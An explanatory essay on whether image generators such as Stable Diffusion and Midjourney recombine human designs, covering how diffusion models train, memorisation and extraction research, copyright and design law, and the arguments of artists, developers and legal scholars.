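# Re-synthesis in generative image models: do they reproduce human designs too closely?

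## What re-synthesis means, and the technical and legal terms needed

An image generator is a computer program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known ones, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E, came into wide use in 2022, and designers now use them for early ideas for lamps, shoes, buildings and characters. Companies trained these programs on very large collections of human-made pictures, often without asking the people who made them. This has led to a dispute about whether the programs produce new images or reassemble existing designs.

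A designer types "dining chair, bent plywood, three legs" into an image model and gets four pictures back. The one that looks good may show a new design, or it may be very close to the Ant, a three-legged plywood chair that the Danish architect Arne Jacobsen designed in 1952. The picture comes without a list of sources, so a designer who doesn't already know the Ant can't tell which it is.

*Interaction Design with Generative AI* (Muehlhaus and Steimle, 2024) reports an eight-week study in a university course, where ten participants used tools built on GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 to design a wearable device for virtual-reality games. Six of the ten, all working on the concept or the physical design, were concerned that they did not know whether, or how much, the generated designs resembled existing products. The group was small and mostly students, so the study provides little evidence of how often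 such resemblance occurs.

Kedar Benjamin, a designer who turned a DALL-E image of a shoe into a 3D-printed product, told Bartlett and Camba (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Product Design Education*, that generators tend to put Nike-like swooshes or Adidas-like triple stripes on shoes. His team was able to keep anything like a swoosh off the final model because the swoosh is so well known. A sole pattern from a small manufacturer would have been much harder to catch, and most of the terms of service that Bartlett and Camba reviewed make users responsible for catching it.

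### Re-synthesis

Re-synthesis is the claim that a generated image recombines existing human designs. Critics also speak of remix or collage; Bartlett and Camba call image generators an "automated remix machine". Re-synthesis is not a legal or technical term, and neither courts nor engineers have a test by that name.

"Re-synthesis" has weaker and stronger senses, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them. In the weak sense, a generator owes its abilities to pictures that people made, which hardly anyone disputes. In the strong sense, parts of a generated design can be traced to particular existing designs, such as a chair's back to one chair and its legs to another. This is a factual claim that could be true of some images and false of others. *When Discourse Stalls* (2025) reports an intermediate sense from the debate among design researchers, where some scholars suspect that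 the tools replicate known patterns and aesthetics from their training data. This could happen without any single object being traceable.

### Five degrees of closeness

It helps to ask what exactly has reappeared. From closest to most distant:

- A near-copy is almost identical to one training image. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, point to earlier experiments in which diffusion models produced close matches of particular photographs, with the same pose, lighting, background and framing.
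- In a partial copy, an object, background or layout from a training image reappears while the rest differs. Think of the blank mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts: same mannequin, same stance, new shirt.
- A recognisable character or product can appear in an output that repeats no particular picture. Super Mario in a pose and a scene that no training image contains is still Super Mario. For products, the example is a new shoe with Nike's swoosh on its side.
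- Style is the manner of a maker or a school, applied to a new subject. *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) tells how someone adapted Stable Diffusion to the work of the illustrator Hollie Mengert, so that a prompt for a princess in a forest, with Mengert's name added, gave a picture that looked like hers.
- An idea is the bare concept: a plumber as the hero of a video game, with nothing of Mario's appearance.

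One image can fall under several of these degrees at once. For an article on the legal risks, the design magazine Dezeen used DALL-E 2 to depict Frank Gehry's Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao as a Van Gogh painting. The image combines Van Gogh's style with Gehry's recognisable building, which Van Gogh never painted because he died a century before it existed.

Researchers divide the scale in different places, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) sorts pairs of images into near-duplicates, style copies and non-copies. Mario in a new pose doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The paper's test set has only about 25 near-duplicate pairs, compared with roughly 200 style copies and 1,000 non-copies, because near-duplicates are rare and difficult to produce with modern models. Findings from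 this kind of test concern the top of the list above and provide almost no evidence about characters.

### Training and generation in a diffusion model

Much of the research on copying concerns diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise from pictures. Noise is random variation in the values that make up a picture, like the static on an old television with no signal. To make an image, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it until a picture remains.

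What training leaves behind is a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, often billions of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published in May 2025, explains that these numbers start out random, so that a new network turns its input into nothing meaningful. Training then shows the network examples, measures how well it does on them and nudges the weights in whatever direction improves the result. For a text-to-image diffusion model, a single round goes like this:

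1. The training program takes a picture and its caption from the training set, say a photograph with the caption "oak chair by a window".
2. It picks a noise level at random and mixes that much noise into the picture. At a low level the chair is still plain to see. At the highest, practically nothing of it remains.
3. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
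4. The program compares the estimate with the noise it really added and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error. The usual measure of error, which Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, write out, is the squared difference between the two.

The program repeats this over the whole training set. Stable Diffusion's developer told the Copyright Office that it had used a filtered subset of two billion captioned images. Researchers at Cornell trained a model on far fewer, about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

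When a picture is almost all noise, a caption such as "oak chair" is the best available clue to what the picture shows, so training ties words to shapes and textures.

Generation uses the same model but starts without a picture. The program fills a canvas with random noise and gives the model the user's prompt in place of the training caption. The model estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and these steps repeat. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. For our designer, this means roughly that the outline of the chair appears first and the grain of the plywood late. Different starting noise produces a different chair from the same prompt, which is how one request can yield four pictures.

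Stable Diffusion and other latent diffusion models add and remove noise in a compressed version of the picture. An encoder first turns the picture into a smaller array of numbers, and after denoising, a decoder turns the result back into a full image. Some image generators that do not use diffusion cut pictures into small units, or tokens, and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

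The program does not look up a training picture in any of these steps. Dezeen's *AI exposes designers and architects to copyright complications say experts* is therefore wrong to say that diffusion models draw on a vast database and stitch an image together from it. But the weights may hold enough information to rebuild some training pictures. This capacity to output a near-copy of all or part of a particular training image is called memorisation. Extraction is deliberately prompting or sampling a model to recover its training images. Developers aim for generalisation, which the Copyright Office defines as learning patterns that extend to new situations instead of simply memorising the examples. A model can generalise over most of its training set while memorising a few images in it.

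### The legal terms

Copyright protects expression, the particular form a work takes, but not the idea behind it. Anyone may draw a video-game plumber, but the combination of Mario's face, cap and overalls is expression. When US courts compare two works, they first filter out whatever copyright does not cover, such as facts, ideas and stock elements of a genre, and then compare what is left.

How much protection is left varies a great deal. Haviv and colleagues use the lawyers' terms "thin" and "thick" protection. A standard product photograph gets thin protection, which stops little beyond exact or almost exact copying. A well-developed character gets thick protection, which also covers the character in new poses, scenes and media. So legal risk doesn't simply rise with visual closeness. The shop mannequin is arguably too generic for copyright to protect, even when reproduced line for line,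 while an image of Mario may well infringe even if it matches no existing picture. Style is mostly free to copy, since copyright generally protects specific works and not an artist's general manner.

To win an infringement case in the United States, a copyright owner must show two things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a briefing for Congress updated in November 2026. The first is actual copying. Direct proof is often lacking, so courts accept circumstantial evidence that the alleged copier had access to the original. For an image generator, evidence that the developer trained it on the work might show access. If the designer with the plywood chair has never seen the Ant, they cannot have copied it with a pencil, but an image generator they use may have been trained on a hundred photographs of it.

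The owner must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the later work takes enough protected expression from the earlier one. This has no precise definition. Some courts ask whether the two works share a "total concept and feel", and others ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would fail to tell them apart. Two images could easily meet one test but not the other.

Even then, a defendant may have a defence in fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying in the United States. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the market for it. AI companies rely on fair use mainly to justify the copies they make for training, but it can also cover an output, such as a parody.

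Copyright is only one of the rights that can protect furniture, shoes and other products. The European Union's top court recently distinguished it from design right in disputes over dining tables and a modular furniture system. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that a useful object is a work protected by copyright if it reflects its author's free and creative choices. A rival infringes by recognisably reproducing those creative elements, whether or not the two objects make the same overall visual impression. Overall impression is central to a design registration, however. IPPT's summary of the same judgment, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), explains that a design must be new and must differ in overall impression from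 earlier designs, and that its protection is much shorter than under copyright.

A trade mark is different again. It protects a sign that shows buyers whose goods they are looking at, like the swoosh. In simplified form, for a generated shoe in Europe:

| Right | Main question | Does it help that the designer created the shoe independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Do creative elements of an earlier shoe reappear recognisably? | Yes, independent creation is not infringement |
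| Registered design | Does the shoe make the same overall impression as a registered one? | No |
| Trade mark | Would buyers connect the shoe with another company's brand? | No |

The last column matters most to designers. A shoe can infringe a registered design without being copied from it, though most of the public argument about image generators is about copying. The nearest US equivalent of a registered design is the design patent.

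### Three positions

Critics hold that image generators recombine human work without permission, and many of them think this is wrong even when nobody can identify which work went into a given image. Defenders answer that training extracts general concepts, such as what chairs look like or how light falls on oak, and that the models use these to make new images. Haviv and colleagues take a third view, that memorisation inside a model is not the same as copying in law, so infringement should be judged by comparing an individual output with the protected expression of an individual work.

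Some disagreements about re-synthesis are factual: how a model produces an image outside its training set, how to measure whether two images are alike, how often near-copies and familiar characters appear in practice, and whether developers can prevent them. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. These include whether taking a style wrongs anyone, whether a model's weights are themselves a copy of its training images, and whether a company that sells an image generator owes anything to the designers of the chairs in its training set when a generated chair resembles none of them.

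## The view that image generators recombine human work without permission

Critics object both to the pictures that image generators produce and to the way companies built the generators. Their case usually runs in four steps:

1. A generator has nothing to work from except pictures that people made.
2. Its outputs therefore derive from those pictures.
3. The people who made the pictures never agreed to this, and nobody credited or paid them.
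4. The outputs now compete with those people for work.

Three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the online art community DeviantArt, which had released its own generator, in the United States in January 2023. They were the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the painter Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, who works for film and game companies. In *Class Action Complaint*, Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz (2023) said that Stability AI had copied billions of pictures without permission, including more than 200 of Andersen's. They also said that the generators compete with artists, because someone who wants a new picture in a particular artist's style can now type the artist's name into a prompt instead of paying the artist. According to the complaint, people were already selling the results online.

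### The collage argument

The complaint calls Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool". In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Matthew Butterick argues on the artists' behalf that training adds noise to a picture step by step while the program records what each step does. The program can then run the steps backwards to recover the picture with some details missing, just as a JPEG file loses details but is still a copy. On this account, the finished model stores compressed pictures, and a prompt makes the program blend some of them.

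Butterick's example of blending is a 2020 experiment at UC Berkeley. Researchers mixed two pictures of faces pixel by pixel and got something like a double exposure. When they compressed both faces first, mixed the compressed versions and then denoised the result, they got one convincing face. Butterick argues that copyright law should treat the two methods alike, because each makes a new picture out of two old ones.

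Much of this description of the mechanism is wrong. Training doesn't keep a record of steps for each picture, because every picture adjusts the same weights. The model is also too small to hold an archive of the pictures. *Invasive Diffusion* puts the size of the Stable Diffusion model at 4 gigabytes, which is two bytes for each of the two billion training pictures, or enough for two letters of text. For the faces, the researchers chose two pictures and fed them in, whereas a user who types a prompt feeds in none.

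The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) warned within weeks that the collage description might not accurately reflect how generators work. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the judge told the artists in October 2023 to supply facts about how the compressed copies infringed.

Two bytes is an average, though, so "compressed copy" may still fairly describe the few pictures that a model has memorised, but not the training set as a whole.

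### Does "derived from" imply "reproduces"?

Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* reports that the artists conceded no output was likely to closely match any particular training picture. Butterick writes that outputs "may or may not outwardly resemble the training images", but still counts every output as a derived work because all the visual information in the system came from those images.

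That last step doesn't follow, at least if a derived work has to contain something of the original. The model could not draw an oak chair without the thousands of chair photographs in its training set. But if any one of those photographs were removed and the model retrained, it would probably draw chairs just as well. A generated chair can therefore depend on the whole collection without containing the legs or back of any particular chair.

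In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) worries instead that the collage claim, if it succeeded, would also condemn ordinary collage made with scissors and glue.

Critics have a good reply that doesn't depend on the claim about reproduction. A reader commenting under *Invasive Diffusion* accepted that the program neither stores images nor patches them together, but called this "completely irrelevant" because nobody could have built the tool without those images. Goetze quotes a digital artist who compares AI companies to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The farmer loses money even though the bread looks nothing like the wheat. This argument rests on consent and competition, and requires only the weak sense of re-synthesis.

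### Three complaints inside the word "theft"

On the television programme *60 Minutes*, the artist Molly Crabapple called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, takes the accusation seriously but answers that theft means depriving someone of property, and the artists still have their pictures. Goetze, who does think AI art is theft, agrees that "heist" is false if taken literally, and reads it as emphasis. That leaves at least three complaints that the word can stand for:

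| Complaint | What someone takes | Must the output resemble someone's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A work, or part of one | Yes, a particular work |
| Uncredited borrowing (plagiarism) | Credit for what another person made or developed | Usually: a work or a recognisable style |
| Use of labour without consent | The benefit of another person's work | No |

Goetze accepts that generators sometimes output near-copies, even for users who didn't ask for them, but considers this too uncommon to support a complaint against generators in general.

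Plagiarism requires a person who claims the credit. A student who hands in a DALL-E picture as their own digital painting deceives the teacher, but there is no deception if the assignment was to write a good prompt. Neither case has much to do with the artists whose work is in the training set. The dispute involves them mainly because generators can imitate their styles. Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, users found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt produced high-quality fantasy scenes. Rutkowski said that interest in his commissioned work fell, and Stability AI disabled the function only after he objected in public.

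Imitation can also damage an artist's reputation. Internet trolls had edited Andersen's comics to carry racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that the edited strips weren't hers. After image generators later learned to mimic parts of her style, she wrote in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (Andersen, 2022) that AI had reduced her life's work to an algorithm. In *AI Art and its Impact on Artists*, Jiang, Brown and colleagues (2023) list reputational damage, lost income, plagiarism and copyright infringement as harms to artists, and want laws requiring companies to disclose their training data.

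The demand for credit is harder to make sense of when the output doesn't resemble any particular artist's work. Some online art communities ban AI pictures because they come without a list of sources. A complete list for a Stable Diffusion picture would have two billion entries. Goetze finds these bans odd, since artists don't usually have to list their own sources.

### The Mengert case

All three complaints apply to the model that imitated the illustrator Hollie Mengert, but they are distinct. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, made it in 2022 by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new pictures. He used 32 of Mengert's illustrations and DreamBooth, a technique from Google that can teach a model a new person, object or style from a handful of images. Training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu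 had not known Mengert's work before he helped another user who had been struggling to build a model of it. He then released the result under Mengert's name for anyone to use.

In *Invasive Diffusion*, Mengert said she would have refused if anyone had asked her. She couldn't have given permission for many of the pictures anyway, because she had made them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who own them. Her consent was therefore separate from the copyright owners' permission, though critics tend to treat the two as the same. A licensing scheme that paid copyright owners would have paid those clients for the pictures.

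Mengert also didn't think the results looked like her work. Boing Boing's *Illustrator discovers her art was used to train an AI art generator* (2022) said they looked a lot like it, "at least at a first glance". Mengert thought the model had picked up brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called the most surface-level part of art, but had missed the relatable characters she prides herself on. Having her name on the tool bothered her most.

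Kalu argued that nobody can copyright a style and that the model makes new images instead of collages. He saw no moral difference between his model and ordinary Stable Diffusion, but he conceded that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". When he heard how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

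Removing the name dealt with much of the complaint about credit and reputation, but not the complaint about labour, because the renamed model still got its abilities from the same 32 pictures. The labour complaint is just as strong if Mengert is right that the model failed to capture her style.

### Labour without consent

Goetze's own argument is about labour and starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so they also own what they make from materials they have a right to use. An artist works with materials such as ideas, techniques, stories and old works in the public domain, and so owns the resulting picture. A developer who takes that picture to build a model is like someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain, whose work doesn't give them a right to the cake.

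Goetze argues that theft is wrong because it uses something that belongs to a person in a way that person hasn't consented to. On this view, taking a picture can be theft even though, unlike taking grain, it leaves the original in place. Goetze adds that consent depends on shared expectations, which distinguishes training a model from the borrowing that artists do all the time. Artists who post pictures online expect other artists to study them, but until recently most had no idea that anyone was gathering the pictures to train models. Goetze compares them to people who post about their lives on Facebook for their friends and then find a company using the posts to target advertising.

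This account is plausible for 2022, but expectations change. An illustrator who posts a picture in 2026 very likely knows that a company may train on it. If consent depended only on what people expect, posting would now count as agreement, but knowing about a practice is different from freely accepting it. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007. In many countries, users have no practical way to opt out. An artist who leaves Instagram in protest also loses access to people there who might hire them.

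Bozenhard replies to the philosopher James McIntyre, who argued in 2026 that websites are like art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look while banning cameras, and a website's owner may let people browse while banning the programs that collect training data. Artists could then negotiate for protection with whoever runs the site. Bozenhard objects that few artists have the bargaining power, and proposes a different ground for restricting training. He argues that people who borrow from other artists can explain and answer for how they did it, which he calls "inspirational responsibility", whereas a model can't. This overlooks how much a person may be involved. Bozenhard does consider blaming developers, but worries that responsibility would be spread across too many of them. The Mengert case, however, involved one student, who explained himself when a journalist called. Bozenhard also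 leaves open what legal right artists would get.

Goetze's remaining argument is that image generators can benefit large technology companies at the expense of people who already earn little. Human artists borrow slowly and from a few works at a time, while a generator trained on billions of pictures can produce images fast enough to take income from those people. Goetze thinks this would be unjust even if the companies paid royalties.

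But then it would be unjust even without theft. A columnist for the Prindle Institute (2025) asks whether critics would still object to a model trained entirely on public-domain art. The Cornell model, which was trained on Creative Commons images, comes close to this. It avoids much of the complaint about consent, although probably few people who chose those licences had image generators in mind, and illustrators could still lose commissions to a model like it.

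Painters also lost work to photography. Crabapple answers that comparison in Document Journal (2023) by saying that "cameras aren't built on paintings". The grievance is that the artists' own work was used to build the tools for replacing them. This seems to be the best version of the critics' case, because it explains why artists mind more than other workers displaced by machines, and it doesn't require any output to resemble a particular picture.

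Some lawyers have begun to take a similar view. Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, notes that the US Copyright Office suggested that training may infringe when outputs "dilute the market" for similar works, even if the outputs are not substantially similar to any of those works. A federal judge in California made a similar argument a month later. *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) instead draws on the law governing benefits that one party gains unfairly at another's expense.

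### What artists said in 2025 and 2026

Hostility to AI is high among working artists. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which 99% of the artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. People with strong feelings are probably more likely to answer such a poll, but that bias would have to be large to produce a figure of 99%.

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) quotes an art director who said that "only the CEO and staff immediately beneath him" seemed to like generative AI. Another participant found it demoralising to watch younger artists give up. An illustrator and designer complained that people online now look at art more to work out whether it is AI-generated than to enjoy it. These complaints are about jobs and trust, and they would apply even if no output were a copy.

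*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, describes how artists resist through "data strikes", in which they delete or withhold their work, and "data poisoning", in which they publish misleading material to spoil AI training. It also points to a double standard in which technology platforms have long enforced big companies' copyrights strictly, while AI developers collected independent artists' pictures without asking.

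Artists don't agree on a remedy. One quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) wants a tax on anyone who uses AI art trained on an artist's work, which would let the training continue. An earlier survey, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), suggests that artists don't entirely oppose the use of their art as training data, but do oppose companies profiting from it. Mengert would have refused permission. Artists who want payment would also need someone to negotiate it. In the workplace survey, 38% of respondents worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% were members.

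## The view that image generators learn general concepts and make new images

Defenders of image generators argue that a model learns general concepts from pictures people made and can then draw a chair that nobody has designed. They accept that the models depend on those pictures but deny that the outputs consist of pieces of them.

In July 2023, Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems "depend entirely on vast quantities of copyrighted work" (*Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, 2023). Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told the subcommittee that the model is like a student visiting a library or an art gallery (*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2023). He said it learns what fur looks like on a "dog", how light interacts with "water" and which look goes with the word "Renaissance", and that the models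 do not "collage" or "stitch" original works together. The law professor Matthew Sag made the same comparison for language models, saying they are more like students than like scribes copying in a monastery (IPWatchdog, *Senate IP Subcommittee Mulls Federal Right of Publicity*, 2023).

When Disney and Universal sued it, Midjourney (2025) argued in court that its program doesn't retrieve stored pictures and that each new image is "synthesized from scratch".

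### The size of the model

The best-known argument for this view is that a model can't contain two billion pictures if it has no room for them.

The developers' notes on the first version of Stable Diffusion, which the code-hosting site GitLink reproduces, give its main network 860 million weights. At four bytes per weight, that makes 3.44 billion bytes. Stability AI's expert gave the same download size, 3.44 gigabytes, when the photo agency Getty Images took the company to court in London, according to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*. Brooks puts the training set at two billion captioned pictures. So:

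3,440,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,000,000,000 pictures ≈ 1.7 bytes per picture

That is about 14 zeros and ones for each picture. CompVis, the research group behind Stable Diffusion, describes the model in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. By the dimensions given there, the compressed version of a picture 512 pixels square has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Even at one byte each, these would take up nearly 10,000 times the space available.

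Other estimates differ because they count different things. In April 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calculated less than one byte per picture by dividing four gigabytes by more than five billion pictures. But five billion is the size of the whole collection from which the developers selected their training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give 890 million weights and only 160 million training pictures, or about 22 bytes per picture. Two billion pictures is probably too high as well. The model card lists 237,000 steps for the first stage of training, at 2,048 pictures per step, which makes about 485 million pictures. Most of the two billion therefore can't have been used in that stage, and the later stages used smaller selections.

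Even 22 bytes per picture is far too little to archive the training set. But a hundred pictures at 16,384 bytes each would need only 1.6 million bytes, about one two-thousandth of the file. A model doesn't store pictures separately, but the sum shows that an average of 1.7 bytes per picture doesn't rule out storing a few in full.

Nasr and colleagues extracted over a hundred near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. CompVis had written in Stable Diffusion's model card that it hadn't removed duplicates from the training data and saw "some degree of memorization" of the duplicated pictures. Brooks was therefore generally right to tell the Senate that the model does not store its training material, but wrong about the pictures that can be extracted. Brooks's testimony also mentions the risk that a determined user could get a "lookalike work" out of a model.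 EFF was more careful, setting aside whether the model stores a copy of any single picture and saying that the owner of a picture the model did reproduce would have the strongest case.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge, Smith (2025), also wrote that the model does not store training data. This adds little, because Getty did not claim otherwise.

The size argument has another problem, which matters more to designers. It counts bytes per picture, but many pictures can show the same design. Forty points, or 80 bytes at one byte per coordinate, would be enough for a rough outline of Jacobsen's Ant chair. At the average rate, a hundred photographs of the chair share about 170 bytes. If ten thousand training pictures show Mario, they share about 17,000 bytes, as much as one whole compressed picture. A model could therefore store a great many famous designs with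 almost no pictures.

### New combinations

Brooks's example of a new image is "a photorealistic astronaut riding a pig", which a model can draw without ever having seen one. A critic could answer that this is re-synthesis, with the astronaut taken from one picture and the pig from another. Both sides agree that the model combines things, but they disagree about whether those things are pieces of particular pictures or general concepts. The image is a partial copy if the spacesuit matches one particular NASA photograph, but the defenders are right about it if the spacesuit has the usual features of spacesuits and matches no particular one. Finding out which is true requires a search of the training set, or an experiment that deliberately leaves some combinations out of training, because the image alone doesn't show it.

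The generators' mistakes are more informative. Early image generators were notoriously bad at hands, and Brooks showed the senators a generated hand with nine fingers. A program that pasted in a photograph of a hand would have produced five. *When Discourse Stalls* describes a similar case in architecture. A firm trying out AI for facades and stairwells got striking pictures in the fluid manner of the architect Zaha Hadid, but the staircases had landings that no engineer could build and balustrades attached to floors that weren't there, which no photograph of a finished building would show.

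This is good evidence against the idea that models paste in whole objects. It is weaker evidence that they have learned concepts, since someone who has the concept of a hand knows how many fingers it has. A blend of several photographed hands, which is roughly what Butterick describes, might also have nine fingers. CompVis conceded in the model card that the first Stable Diffusion had trouble with "A red cube on top of a blue sphere", so it had only partly learned how to combine even simple objects.

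Some philosophers and artists also think image generators can produce original work. The philosopher Matthew Silk argues in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art* (2025) that models are partly random and can create "novelty out of what has come before". Randomness ensures that the images vary, but if a model generates four chairs, one could still reproduce the existing Ant chair.

Downey, in *If we fully engage with how generative AI works*, points to artists who use generators in ways that are hard to call copying. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst altered pictures of Herndon to exaggerate features such as her red hair, labelled them with her name and trained a model on them. The model's pictures of "Holly Herndon" then became more and more outlandish. Refik Anadol used 1.2 million images collated by the International Space Station to build a constantly changing landscape. In both works,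 much of the originality comes from the training pictures, which the artists chose or made themselves. The works show that people can make original art with these models, but not that a designer who types "dining chair" will get an original chair. Downey similarly distinguishes artists who investigate how the models work from those who casually use them to make yet more images.

### Ideas and styles are free to all

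The legal version of the defence starts from the rule that copyright doesn't protect ideas. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) argue that machine-learning systems copy works mostly to get at the parts that copyright doesn't protect. For example, the maker of a self-driving car needs photographs of stop signs to teach the car to recognise them, and has no interest in the photographer's lighting. A person could learn the same thing by looking, but a computer must first copy the whole photograph. A US court set a precedent when it let the video game publisher Accolade copy Sega's software because Accolade needed to find out how games communicated with Sega's console.

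Lemley and Casey conclude that training should generally be fair use. They add that giving artists a right to refuse wouldn't get them paid, because no company could find and bargain with millions of copyright owners, so the training wouldn't happen. Lee (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, but argues instead that developers copy works for the further purpose of creating and improving a new technology.

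The stop-sign example fits image generators badly, because a car maker has no use for lighting and composition, while Midjourney's customers pay for them. Lemley and Casey anticipated this problem before the public could use Stable Diffusion, with OpenAI's music generator MuseNet as their example. They wrote that fair use "can—and should—become much tougher" to establish when the aim is to copy expression, for instance by training a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande. Anyone who cites *Fair Learning* in defence of image generators ought to cite that passage too.

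Defenders of this view reply that lighting a chair from a window on the left is also an idea, which anyone may use. Only a photographer's particular combination of choices is expression, so a model that has learned about window light in general has not copied anything that copyright protects.

EFF argues that a model may also learn a style, just as art students do in a class. If borrowing any aspect of another person's art were infringement, you could be sued for copying how your favourite artist draws eyes. Silk gives the example of *Cuphead*, a video game that obviously borrows from early Disney cartoons without infringing Disney's rights.

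EFF also points out that a model learns some of an artist's style from other people's pictures, labelled as being "in the style of" that artist. This weakens an objection from Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, quoted in *Unfair Learning* (Atkinson, 2025). She argues that if a model can produce recognisable riffs on an artist's works, the developer presumably trained it on those works. That is a reasonable inference for most artists, but a less reliable one for an artist with many imitators. The inference wasn't needed in the Mengert case, because Kalu said which pictures he had used.

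Still, "styles are free" became the rule when imitating a style took skill and time. *Invasive Diffusion* quotes the most popular comment on the post announcing the Mengert model, in which the commenter asked how she must feel now that "thousands of people can now copy her style of works almost exactly". The rule was fair to her when only a few illustrators could do this, but it may not be now that anyone can. EFF accepts that artists are in a precarious position, but argues that stronger copyright would mostly help the powerful companies that already squeeze them. Mengert's case supports this argument, since Disney and Penguin Random House owned many of the pictures.

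### The comparison with human learning

Midjourney told the court that training is "akin to how humans learn to draw or paint". It said people learn by "internalizing patterns and techniques", not by memorising individual works. Designers do learn from earlier designs, and *When Discourse Stalls* notes that they were arguing about inspiration and attribution long before AI. At this level the comparison is sound, because repeated exposure to many examples builds a general ability that doesn't depend on remembering each one.

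Image generators need far more examples than people do, but they process them much faster. Lemley and Casey call machines "remarkably slow learners" because they may need billions of examples. A child can learn what a chair is from only a few. Atkinson, a critic of the comparison with human learning, objects that machines are far too fast, since a model can take in thousands of books a day and even an ambitious reader manages only a couple. By the figures in CompVis' model card, training Stable Diffusion 1.4 meant processing about 2.4 billion pictures (counting repeats) on 256 chips in a little over three weeks. That is roughly a thousand pictures a second, far more than any child could look at.

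Atkinson argues that this difference matters because copyright law was built around human limits. The law can let everyone look at a painting in a gallery because visitors forget most of the details, but a model sometimes retains them. Defenders treat those cases as a defect, which Brooks calls overfitting and says developers can reduce by removing duplicates. They also argue that each picture matters less in a larger training set, and Silk calls the effect of a single image "infinitesimal". This answers the complaint about copying, but not the complaint that the model competes with the people who supplied the pictures.

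Atkinson's main argument is that if learning excuses a company that copies millions of books and films without paying, it should also excuse a person who does the same, and then hardly anyone would need to pay for a novel. Lemley and Casey partly accept this. They want fair learning to cover people as well, such as the scientists at the oil company Texaco who lost a court case over photocopying journal articles for the data in them. But they would still expect people to pay for a novel, because readers want the novelist's expression. This distinction between facts and expression works well for stop signs and journal data, but it is less helpful to a company whose customers want beautiful pictures.

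The comparison between models and human designers is weakest on judgement. A designer who knows Danish furniture will notice a sketch turning into the Ant, and can change it or acknowledge the source. Atkinson points out that a model is not aware of what copyright protects. Midjourney replies that its program is a tool, that users direct it and must respect other people's rights, and that the company "cannot know whether any particular image is infringing" until a copyright owner complains. But a user who could judge how much borrowing is proper may never have seen the Ant, and the model, which has been trained on photographs of it, can't make that judgement.

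## The view that copying should be judged one image at a time

People who hold the third position think critics and defenders are both trying to settle too much at once. On this view, copying is a relation between one picture and one earlier work. To find out whether a three-legged plywood chair copies the Ant, we would compare the two chairs, without first asking whether furniture designers in general are original. A generated chair should be judged the same way.

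In *ARTificial*, an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, Mantegna (2024) thinks the useful question is whether a model's outputs infringe rights in the works behind them, and that courts have to answer it case by case. She sets aside the question of whether a model "really" creates, comparing it to asking whether a plane can fly like a bird when both are plainly in the air.

Neither side can therefore settle whether a given chair copies the Ant by making a general claim about image models. Every output depends on pictures that people made, whether or not it copies one of them. And even if the model has learned what chairs look like in general, it may still have copied the Ant this time, just as a student who has spent three years learning the principles of furniture design can still trace a chair.

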